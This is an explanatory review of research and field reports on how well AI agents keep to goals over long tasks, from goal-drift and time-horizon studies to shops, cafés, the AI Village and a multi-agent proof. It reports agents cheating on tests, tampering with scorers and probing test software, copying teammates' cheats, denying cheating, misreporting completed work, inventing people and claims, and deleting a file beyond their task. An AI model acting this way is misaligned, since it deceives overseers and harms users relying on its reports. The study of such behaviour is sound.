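Menon and colleagues then had each model take over from a GPT-4o mini agent that had already drifted, with that agent's full record in its context. They measured drift as the share of the portfolio in the wrong stocks. Qwen3 235B and the version of Gemini 2.5 Flash without reasoning generally continued in the wrong direction. The reasoning versions of Gemini and Claude usually recognised the right goal but had trouble getting back to it. Only GPT-5.1 and GPT-5 mini consistently got back to it. An agent that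 relies on notes or on other agents' work can therefore inherit a mistake even if it would never drift by itself.

In another test, the researchers changed the goal in the agent's system prompt, which contains its standing instructions, from profits to emissions after 15 quarters without telling the agent. GPT and Gemini models switched at once. Qwen3 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 without reasoning kept pursuing profits, while Claude with reasoning usually switched. The researchers count switching as the right response. It is right for a tool, but a person who had worked toward a goal for years wouldn't drop it just because someone had changed their written instructions. The models that were best at keeping to an assigned goal were also quick to give it up for a new one, which suggests that they were following the prompt more than pursuing a goal of their own.

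These experiments used one simulated firm and models from 2025. Menon and colleagues also tested agents in a hospital emergency room setting, where the agent had to put insured patients first while sicker ones waited and sometimes died. An agent that drifts from that goal is arguably behaving better than one that keeps to it. The effect of inherited records differed a lot between the firm and the hospital.

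### How long a task a model can complete

Long tasks test whether an agent can keep to a goal, as well as whether it has the skills. A programmer tracking down a difficult bug, for example, has to remember what she is trying to fix and what she has already ruled out. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* summarizes a model's performance on such tasks as a time horizon, which is how long a human expert takes to do tasks that the model completes half the time.

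METR has more than a hundred tasks, mostly in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity. It pays skilled people to do most of them, runs each agent six times on each task, and fits a curve of this form:

$$p(t) = \frac{1}{1 + (t/h)^{\beta}}$$

Here p is the model's chance of success on a task that takes a person time t, h is the time horizon, and β sets how steeply p falls as tasks get longer. If h is two hours and β is 1, the model succeeds on 50% of two-hour tasks, 80% of half-hour tasks and 20% of eight-hour tasks. Its horizon for 80% reliability is therefore half an hour.

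A model's time horizon is based on how long tasks take people. Agents usually finish several times faster, so a model with a two-hour horizon usually works for less than two hours. The parts of a long task also have to depend on one another, so solving a thousand separate one-hour problems doesn't give a model a thousand-hour horizon.

GPT-5 had a horizon of about 2 hours and 17 minutes. On tasks that took people between 90 minutes and three hours, it always succeeded at about a third, always failed at another third, and had mixed results on the rest. If it failed mainly by losing track of its goal at random moments, we would expect mixed results on nearly all of them. The results fit better with a model that can solve some kinds of problem and not others, so the horizon probably measures ability more than persistence.

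In a January revision, METR (2026) estimated that horizons had doubled every 131 days since 2023, faster than its previous estimate of 165 days. Starting from GPT-5 in August 2025, that rate would give a horizon of about 30 hours by early December 2026. But METR has too few hard tasks to confirm this. When it added an early version of Claude Mythos Preview in May, it warned that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable.

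The human times come only from people who finished. They measure how long the work takes, but not how many people gave up, so we can't use them to compare persistence. The people were also new to each project, and someone who already knew the code would probably be faster.

### Preferences that nobody assigned

If a model had preferences of its own, its choices should stay much the same when someone rewords the question, and they should affect what it does as well as what it says. Mazeika and colleagues (2025), in *Utility Engineering*, looked for such preferences by asking models to choose between pairs of outcomes, such as receiving money or saving lives. They then looked for utilities, numbers that represent how much a model values each outcome, that best predicted the choices:

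$$P(x \succ y) = \Phi\left(\frac{\mu_x - \mu_y}{\sqrt{\sigma_x^2 + \sigma_y^2}}\right)$$

The left side is the probability that the model chooses x over y, and Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. Each outcome has an average utility μ and a variance σ², which allows for inconsistent answers. If x has a utility of 2, y has a utility of 1 and both variances are 0.5, the model should choose x about 84% of the time. No set of utilities would fit a model that consistently preferred tea to coffee, coffee to juice, and juice to tea.

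Larger models fitted this description better, and their answers to open-ended questions also matched their utilities more closely. The researchers concluded that value systems emerge as models grow. Some of the values were disturbing; for example, GPT-4o seemed to value lives in some countries more than in others.

Consistency is necessary for having preferences but not sufficient. A model trained on millions of opinions about money and human life may predict a typical answer to each question, and those answers could form a consistent ranking even if the model had no preferences. The model also gives up nothing when it makes a hypothetical choice. To show that a preference guides action, researchers would have to let a model pursue the outcome its answers favor and see whether it gives up something else to get it.

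In *Lessons from a Chimp*, Summerfield and colleagues (2025) make a broader criticism by comparing research on scheming, in which an AI system secretly pursues goals its developers don't want, to attempts in the 1970s to teach language to apes. The ape researchers relied heavily on anecdotes, attributed human traits to animals too readily, and lacked a clear theory of what they were testing. The chimpanzee Nim seemed to converse in sign language until researchers studied the recordings and saw how often his signs followed his teachers' prompts. A model that resists shutdown after being told its goal is important may likewise be following a cue.

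Striking cases are worth reporting for safety even when they are rare, because a powerful system might need to misbehave only once to cause serious harm. But establishing that a model has a stable goal requires comparing its behavior with and without the suspected cue.

Chen, Su and colleagues (2026), in *The Shadow Self*, provide some evidence on how much framing matters. They tested 21 agents for risky actions in scenarios with no harmful instructions. In one, an overwhelmed hospital urgently needs summaries of patient records, and the agent can produce them faster by uploading private records to an outside service. Risky actions were common across models. The agent's persona and whether the scenario seemed real strongly influenced the results, while technical settings such as the randomness of the output made little difference.

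A large effect of persona makes it harder to attribute an action to a lasting preference of the model, although the study didn't set out to test preferences, and people also behave differently when they think a situation isn't real. Some tendencies are more stable. In the potion game, for example, invented words barely changed which goals the models chose. But repeating the same potion could be a habit rather than a sign of what the model values.

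### What cheating reveals about the goal

Reward hacking gives more direct evidence, because it shows what an agent does when a high score and the purpose of the task come apart. Gray Swan's *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, which the security company launched in December 2026, measures how often agents cheat on ordinary tasks. It reports the share of runs with cheating, averaged over 25 scenarios. Faisal (2026), in *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals*, gives further figures from the same test:

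| Model | Runs in which the agent cheated |
|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 0.8% |
| GPT-6.2 Sol | 1.1% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 4.1% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 4.1% |
| Gemini 4 Neon | 8.0% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 14.1% |
| Gemini 4 Hydrogen | 18.6% |
| Grok 4.7 | 50.9% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 62.8% |

Small differences in the table mean little, since the confidence interval for Opus 5.5 runs from 1.2% to 7.8%. But the difference between the top and bottom is far too large to be chance, and it shows that current training methods don't always lead to frequent cheating.

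The test counts several kinds of behaviour as cheating, so a model's overall cheating rate doesn't show which kind it tends towards. Some agents tamper with the program that scores them, which suggests they are pursuing the score. But in one scenario, an agent told to free up space in a shared store deleted a large file that another team was using. It followed the request literally but ignored a limit that most employees would take for granted.

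Other tests have found more widespread cheating. In July, *Every frontier AI model the UK tested for cheating cheated* (Constantin, 2026) reported on cybersecurity tests of five models by the UK's AI Security Institute (UK AISI). All five cheated, and most wouldn't admit it when asked. UK AISI counts an action as cheating if it breaks an explicit rule or goes outside the scope of the task, and treats its results as lower bounds because its monitor may miss cases. These results are compatible with Gray Swan's low rates, because a model that cheats in one run out of a hundred still counts as having cheated. The tasks also differed, and the best models in Gray Swan's table came out months later.

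Some agents may cheat because nobody has told them not to. *Every Model Cheats* (Kouremetis, 2026) tested this with 22 models, 23 cybersecurity tasks and three prompts. Under the ordinary prompt, models passed 41.5% of tasks but solved only 26.1% without cheating. Cheating included searching the internet for the answer. Under the strictest prompt, with a list of forbidden actions and a threat of automatic failure, the cheating rate fell from 33.0% to 8.5%.

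Much of the cheating stopped once the rules were explicit. But eight models still passed some tasks by cheating under the strictest prompt, and four cheated more with a warning than without one. The methods also shifted from searching the web to probing the test's own software. The agents that still cheated had been told clearly what the user wanted, but they pursued a passing result.

### Cheating that spreads between agents

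Seeing a colleague cheat shouldn't change an agent's goal much if that goal is fixed. Vaid tested this in November with 20,111 agents in 17 experiments (*Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, 2026). The agents had to solve programming problems that included one faulty test, which expected a wrong answer. An agent could pass it only by writing code that produced that answer, which the instructions forbade. An honest agent could submit correct code and accept failing the test, or report the fault.

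When agents running on GPT-5.6 Luna worked alone, 7% cheated. In teams with a shared record of everyone's work, 33% cheated in the first round, while the record was still empty. Vaid traced the difference to one sentence telling the teams that code passing the visible tests is accepted. When single agents saw this sentence, 30 of 68 cheated, compared with 4 of 68 team agents who didn't see it.

Among agents whose record included a teammate's accepted cheat, 94% cheated too, compared with 4% when the record contained only honest work. Adding a note that an audit had reversed the acceptance reduced the share who copied the cheat from 96% to 68%. In another experiment, an AI reviewer rejected 171 of 172 cheats, but about a third of the agents who saw those cheats still cheated.

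Vaid considers two explanations. Agents may treat an accepted cheat as permission, and they often gave this reason in writing. One noted that "past team records suggest this approach was deemed acceptable". The effect of the labels also supports this explanation. The record may also simply show agents how to pass a test that no honest solution can pass, and the copying of rejected cheats supports this. Both explanations probably contribute, and neither requires the agents to have wanted to cheat all along.

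The change lasted while the agents kept their context and mostly disappeared without it, since the models' weights never changed. When agents who had seen a cheat accepted were given a new problem and an empty record, 70% cheated again, compared with 32% of agents who hadn't seen one. When fresh agents took over with only written notes from the earlier ones, 39% cheated.

Cheating also spread through networks of 256 agents in which each agent saw the work of six neighbours. Vaid planted one cheater in each network and did not label the submissions. On the first problem, the share of agents that cheated grew from 11% to 30% over three further rounds. When honest agents posted warnings about the faulty test, the share reached only 12%. On a second problem, none of the 3,055 agents cheated, so how far cheating spreads depends heavily on the task.

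In smaller teams, a warning worked much better before the record showed that a cheat had been accepted than afterwards. After the warning, 20% of agents cheated when they could see an unlabelled cheat, compared with 82% when they could see an accepted one.

Claude Opus 5.5 never copied a cheat. It reported the faulty test in all 84 cases in which it saw a teammate's cheat accepted, so at least one model can keep to a rule when its teammates break it. But Vaid tested only one Anthropic model and used only programming problems. Vaid also cites a study by Hu and colleagues in which the earlier Claude Opus 4.7 copied teammates' cheats far more often than GPT-5.5 did.

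## What long-running agents do in practice

Kirgis and colleagues gave their research agents six days, a long time for an experiment, but other agents have run for weeks or months. These agents worked in shops, online projects and video games, where nobody controls everything that happens. People set the main goal in nearly all of these cases. The agents had to keep track of that goal and what they had learned over thousands of steps.

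### A small shop in an office

In early 2025, Anthropic and Andon Labs, a company that tests AI systems, set up a small shop in Anthropic's San Francisco office with a refrigerator, some baskets and an iPad for payment. In this experiment, called Project Vend, Claude Sonnet 3.7 ran the shop for about a month under instructions to make a profit. The agent, named Claudius, chose the stock, set the prices, talked to customers on Slack, and kept notes because the shop's full history wouldn't fit in its context window. Andon Labs staff restocked the shelves and acted as the wholesaler throughout, but they left most business decisions to Claudius.

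Claudius's shop lost money. A customer offered $100 for a six-pack of a soft drink that cost $15 online, and Claudius replied only that it would keep the request in mind. It sold metal cubes for less than it had paid for them. Someone asked why it gave Anthropic employees a 25% discount when they made up 99% of its customers. Claudius agreed that this was a problem and said it would eliminate discount codes, but within days it was offering them again.

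On 31 March 2025, Claudius described a conversation about restocking with a nonexistent Andon Labs employee named Sarah. After a real employee pointed this out, Claudius threatened to find another restocking service. Overnight it claimed to have signed its contract in person at 742 Evergreen Terrace, the fictional address of the Simpsons. The next morning it promised to deliver products itself, wearing a blue blazer and a red tie. When staff objected that a language model can't wear clothes, Claudius tried to send many emails to Anthropic's security team.

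Claudius then noticed that the date was 1 April. Its notes described a meeting with security that never took place. There it had supposedly learned that someone had, as an April Fool's joke, modified it to believe it was human. Claudius gave the staff this explanation and went back to running the shop. The behaviour stopped, but Claudius had replaced one false belief with another and saved the new one in its notes. Anthropic doesn't know what triggered the episode or how Claudius recovered.

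Anthropic's *Project Vend* (2025), published in December, describes a more successful second phase, in which Claude Sonnet 4 and later Sonnet 4.5 largely eliminated the weeks with negative profit margins while the business added machines in New York and London. The agent now had customer records, a web browser, and a display of what it had paid for each item. Staff also made it research prices and delivery times before it answered a request, which Anthropic considers one of the most effective changes. But people had diagnosed the mistakes, written the procedures and installed the newer models, so most of this improvement doesn't count as learning by the agent.

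Anthropic also gave Claudius a manager, a second agent named Seymour Cash. Discounts fell by about 80%, but Seymour Cash tripled the number of refunds and approved requests for lenient treatment about eight times as often as it refused them. The two agents sometimes spent the night exchanging messages about "eternal transcendence" until staff wrote firmer prompts. Both ran on the same model, so Seymour Cash shared many of Claudius's weaknesses.

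### A shop and a café open to the public

Andon Labs opened a larger shop, Andon Market, in San Francisco in April 2026. The company signed a three-year lease and gave an agent named Luna $100,000 and the goal of making a profit. KTVU's *New store managed by AI agents opens in San Francisco* reported that Luna predicted a profit within three months, which the founders thought unlikely. Four months later, the shop had not made a profit, according to Stan's *An AI store manager just fired its first human worker* (2026).

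Luna ran on Claude Sonnet 4.6. It designed the brand, chose the stock, hired the staff and wrote an attendance policy, which it then lost track of. One employee was late for 17 of 23 shifts. For months, Luna issued warnings and arranged extra training but took no action under the employee's contract. Eventually Andon Labs asked it to search its memory for its own rules and consider whether the employee was still a good fit. Luna then recommended dismissal, which people at the company reviewed and carried out. Lukas Petersson, one of the founders, said a human boss would probably have done it much sooner.

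The policy had been in Luna's memory all along, but nothing prompted the agent to look for it. A human manager can forget a policy too, but she would probably remember it by the tenth late arrival. Luna needed a person to ask the right question, so the dismissal is weak evidence that it could manage staff on its own.

Andon Labs also opened a café in Stockholm that April, run by Mona, an agent using Google's Gemini. Mona had a budget of $21,000 and instructions to run the café at a profit, be friendly, and work out the details itself. It arranged the electricity, obtained a permit for outdoor seating, and opened accounts with wholesalers. But by May it had taken in $5,700 and spent over $16,000, according to Landymore's *Researchers Put Google Gemini in Charge of an Entire Coffee Shop* (2026). Its purchases included 3,000 rubber gloves, 6,000 napkins, and canned tomatoes that no dish on the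 menu used. Hanna Petersson of Andon Labs thought the agent forgot its past orders once they dropped out of its context.

Tuutti (2026) reported in *Mona, the AI running a Stockholm café, still can’t turn a profit* that by November the café was getting fewer than ten purchases on most days. On many days, running the model cost at least as much as the café took in. But new cafés often lose money under human managers too, and Andon Labs had no similar human-managed café to compare it with. The repeated ordering mistakes are therefore better evidence of a failure to learn than the losses are.

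### Weekly goals in the AI Village

The AI Village is a public project in which agents from several companies work side by side. AI Digest, which tracks what AI systems can do, has run it every weekday since 1 April 2025. Each agent has its own computer, an email account and access to a group chat. According to Binksmith's *How the AI Village works*, staff usually set a new goal each Monday. In mid-2026 the agents ran for 20 hours a week, and staff typically sent one to four further messages a week to steer them, or one for every 5 to 20 hours of running time.

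After every 40 actions, the software prompts an agent to write down what it wants to remember, then clears the rest of its context. When the notes grow too long, the agent has to shorten them. The notes carry over from one goal to the next, so an agent can build on months of experience, but it can also lose important information. Binksmith writes that an agent sometimes forgets it has a Twitter account and never posts again.

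Tekofsky's *What did we learn from the AI Village in 2025?* describes 19 models that worked on 16 assigned goals from April to December 2025. With help from people in the chat, the agents raised about $2,000 for charity and held an event in a park for 23 people. After staff closed the chat to visitors, the agents recruited 39 people for an experiment but failed to include a control condition.

Newer models kept to their goals better. OpenAI's o3 often abandoned its goal to work on spreadsheets, and once convinced every other agent that a list of 93 contacts existed, which wasted more than eight hours. GPT-5.2 had shown neither problem by the end of the year. Claude Opus 4.5 played 15 games in a chess tournament and made 18 exhibits for an online museum, while Sonnet 3.7 played 8 games and made 8 exhibits. These figures measure pace more than quality. The only checkmates in the tournament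 came from agents that used a chess program to choose their moves.

Some problems persisted despite the project's efforts to fix them. For two weeks in 2025, Gemini 2.5 Pro acted as though it were trapped, when it was actually clicking in the wrong places, and it published a plea for help. Staff repaired its computer and talked with it until the problem seemed to be over. AI Village's *Saving Gemini* reports that in 2026, after more than 1,427 hours of running time, the agent wrote a manifesto about a "hostile, intelligent adversary" in the system. This time staff asked the other agents to help.

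The agent's memory may have kept the problem going. Tekofsky notes that the agent had recorded repeated interface errors during an earlier goal, which led it to expect that the next wrong click would be the system's fault too. The Village runs only one copy of each model, so we can't tell whether another copy of Gemini 2.5 Pro would have behaved the same way. A short experiment that starts with empty notes could easily miss this kind of problem.

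Rewriting notes can also change their meaning. During a fundraiser in 2026, Gemini 3.1 noticed that agents on social media for AIs were talking to themselves in circles and sensibly listed discussions to avoid. When it later shortened its notes, the list became a warning about "context collapse within the simulation". Tekofsky (2026), in *More capable AI, less money raised*, traced the warning back to the original entry.

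The agents raised only $510 in that fundraiser, about a quarter of the 2025 total, even though newer models produced several websites, a promotional video and a quiz. Tekofsky attributes the drop mainly to a smaller audience, since viewers had been the main source of donations the year before. GPT-5.4 also took up a new kind of busywork, repeatedly searching the Village's history to monitor the other agents.

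### Finishing a Pokémon game

Engadget's *Claude isn’t a great Pokémon player, and that’s okay* described Claude's public attempts at Pokémon Red in 2025. The goal was simple, but Claude had not finished the game after more than a month. David Hershey, who led the project at Anthropic, wanted to see how Claude handled very long tasks.

Claude took more than a year and several new models to finish the game. Successive models gradually got better at remembering, finding their way around and giving up plans that weren't working, and extra tools such as saved screenshots helped. So the runs are good evidence of progress from one model to the next, but much weaker evidence that any one model learned by playing.

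A later model played without most of this help. Anthropic's video *Claude Fable 5 beats Pokémon FireRed only using vision* shows the model completing a remake of the same game from screenshots alone, with no maps or navigation aids. The blogger qingze complained that Anthropic hadn't published the harness, the cost, or the number of steps or attempts.

The number of attempts matters because a company can choose which one to show. If a model finishes a game in 10% of its attempts, the chance that at least one of ten attempts succeeds is

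$$1 - 0.9^{10} \approx 65\%$$

The video proves that Fable 5 can finish the game, but not that it usually does.

Fable 5 also knew a lot about the game in advance. When qingze tried to replicate the run, the model mentioned Oak's Parcel, an item in the game, 141 turns before the game showed it. In *The Brave Wanderer*, qingze attributes half of the model's smooth play to memorized walkthroughs, and chose a fan-made Pokémon game from January 2026 for the next test. If a person finished sooner because she had read a walkthrough, we wouldn't say she had found her way by exploring.

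### When nobody assigns a task

Agents that run shops or play games are given a goal. *What Do LLM Agents Do When Left Alone?* (September 2025) describes 18 runs without an assigned goal, using six models from four companies. The software kept each agent reasoning and acting in a continuous loop, in which the agent gave itself feedback and kept a memory from one cycle to the next.

The agents' behaviour fell into three patterns. Some agents built projects over many cycles, some investigated how their own thinking worked, and others developed theories about their own nature. The pattern depended heavily on the model, and some models followed the same one in every run. But the study averaged only three runs per model, so it could have missed less common behaviour.

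Consistent behaviour might reflect a preference, but there are simpler explanations. The models' training data included many stories and essays about machines that wonder what they are. Developers had also trained the models to be useful, which could explain why some produced projects that nobody had asked for. And an agent whose reflections are repeatedly fed back to it will tend to produce more of them.

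The AI Village has also held several weeks without an assigned goal. AI Digest's *Choose your own goal!* (2025) records that in October 2025 the opening message told the agents they wouldn't get a goal and encouraged each to choose one. An agent following the message's instructions therefore couldn't do nothing. The agents' choices included generative art and news digests. In another free week that December, two Claude models wrote philosophical letters to people, while GPT-5 and GPT-5.1 tried to empty their email inboxes, according to a summary by AI Digest (2025).

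AI Digest's *Pursue whatever you'd like to* reports that Gemini 2.5 Pro began a free week in August by announcing that it would document the Village's technical faults, most of which were probably the agents' own mistakes. In December it was cataloguing supposed faults again, with Gemini 3 Pro. Gemini 2.5 Pro had months of error reports in its memory, which may have kept bringing it back to the subject, so its return isn't clear evidence of the lasting interest it would suggest in a person. Claude Sonnet 4.5 wrote the weekly summaries, and AI Digest warns that they may contain mistakes.

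Simulated societies also turn out differently with different models. Fortune (2026) reported in May on one experiment in which a society of Gemini agents committed 683 crimes in 15 days. A society of GPT-5-mini agents committed two crimes but lasted only seven days because the agents neglected their own survival.

### Ten thousand agents on one problem

People chose the goals for the most impressive long efforts. On 8 September 2026, OpenAI published a solution to the Navier–Stokes problem, one of the most famous open problems in mathematics. About 10,000 AI agents found it in 88 hours, according to Live Science ("Why would you ruin your career?", September 2026). Their computer-checked proof shows that the equations of fluid flow can produce infinite speeds under a smooth outside force.

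If every agent worked the whole time, the total would be

$$10{,}000 \times 88 = 880{,}000 \text{ agent-hours}$$

A person working 2,000 hours a year would need 440 years to put in that much time. The comparison is rough, since agents work at a different speed and many of the 10,000 may have duplicated each other's work. But the result shows that a large group of agents can pursue a very hard goal until they reach it.

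The result doesn't show that any single agent could have kept to the goal for 88 hours. A group this large can succeed even if some agents fail or drift from the goal, as long as others make progress and a program can check the proof. By contrast, no program could check in an afternoon whether Luna had chosen the right stock.

There is a dispute over how much people contributed beyond choosing the problem. The mathematician Tristan Buckmaster says OpenAI took up the method after hearing of his unpublished work with Levent Alpöge of Anthropic. OpenAI denies having seen that work. If Buckmaster is right, people supplied an important part of the plan as well as the goal.

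A smaller effort also produced a result that people could test. Oxford e-Research Centre (2026) reported in February that an Anthropic researcher had used 16 agents to write a C compiler, a program that translates C code into instructions a computer can run. The agents wrote all 100,000 lines of the compiler, at a cost of $20,000.

### Paid projects and unprompted errands

Most jobs have less exact standards than a proof. The Remote Labor Index gives agents freelance projects that clients had paid professionals to do, and measures how often the agent's result is at least as good as the professional's. When Mazeika and colleagues introduced it in "Remote Labor Index" (October 2025), the best agent succeeded on 2.5% of projects. "Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2" (Anthropic, November 2026) reports 41.3% for Fable 5.2 at high effort, and about 21% for both Claude Opus 5.5 and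 GPT-6 Astra.

That is more than a sixteenfold increase in 13 months, so field records from 2025 are a poor guide to what agents can now do for a client. But each project comes with a brief, so the index doesn't measure whether an agent would find worthwhile work unasked. It also doesn't measure whether an agent does better on its tenth project for a client than on its first, which is much of what Patel finds lacking in models.

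Some commercial agents now act without waiting for a request. OpenAI's Dots, for example, are personal agents that can browse the web, send email and buy things using accounts the user has connected. Fortune (December 2026), in "OpenAI ramps up fight with Meta Muse...", reports that OpenAI launched them in September for subscribers to its more expensive plans and on 2 December extended them to people paying $20 a month.

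Suppose a Dot reads an email saying its owner's flight was cancelled and books another before she wakes up. It has noticed a problem and chosen a way to solve it, which takes more initiative than answering a question. But the goal comes from its owner, who wants to reach her destination. Few customers would pay for an agent that adopted its own goals.

### What field records reveal and conceal

An experiment can only include the situations its designers think of. In the second phase of Project Vend, an employee proposed a contract to buy a large quantity of onions in January at a price fixed in advance. Claudius and its manager were ready to go ahead until another employee told them that a 1958 US law bans trading in onion futures. Customers also change over time. Anthropic's staff eventually tired of pressing Claudius for discounts, which helped its profits without any improvement in the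 agent.

Field records are less useful for finding causes. The models, tools, prompts and customers all changed between the two phases of Project Vend, so nobody can say how much each contributed to the difference in results.

Descriptions of these projects can also hide how much people helped. *Anthropic's office launched an AI-run vending machine* (Lichtenberg, 2026) describes the original idea as an agent running a business with "no human input", but Anthropic's own account mentions people who restocked the shelves, had to approve purchases in the second phase, and rescued the agents from trouble with customers. In Andon Market's *On Running a Real Business*, a post written in the shop agent's voice, the agent claims to make dozens of decisions a day, mostly without human input, and to consult a human "Board" when it gets stuck. Counting decisions would still leave out help such as the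 single question that led Luna to its attendance policy.

Outsiders also help, often without having agreed to. Mona sent suppliers emails with the subject "EMERGENCY" to cancel or change mistaken orders. The programmer Willison (2026) objects to experiments that take up people's time in this way, and wants a person to check any action that affects others. The AI Village now requires staff to approve an agent's messages to people who haven't contacted it first. It introduced this rule after its agents had tried to send about 300 emails, most containing false claims about partnerships or about who was using their work.

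Agents also sometimes misreport their own work. Claude Opus 4 claimed to have completed more than 50 tests in the Village when it had done only a fraction of them. Tekofsky's team searched 109,000 summaries of the agents' reasoning and found 64 cases, about 0.06%, in which an agent expressed an intention to make something up and then did so. This count excludes false claims that agents made without stating such an intention.

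The organizations behind these projects also have reasons to publicize them. Anthropic sells the model that ran its shop, and Barmann (2026), in *That AI Store Manager In Cow Hollow Just Fired Its First Human*, sees no clear purpose for Andon Market except to promote Andon Labs. Publicity doesn't always favour successes, because a mistake like ordering 3,000 rubber gloves gets more attention than a correct bread order. The best remedy for selective reporting is to publish the whole record. The AI Village has released more than a year of its agents' transcripts, so researchers can now study the uneventful days too.
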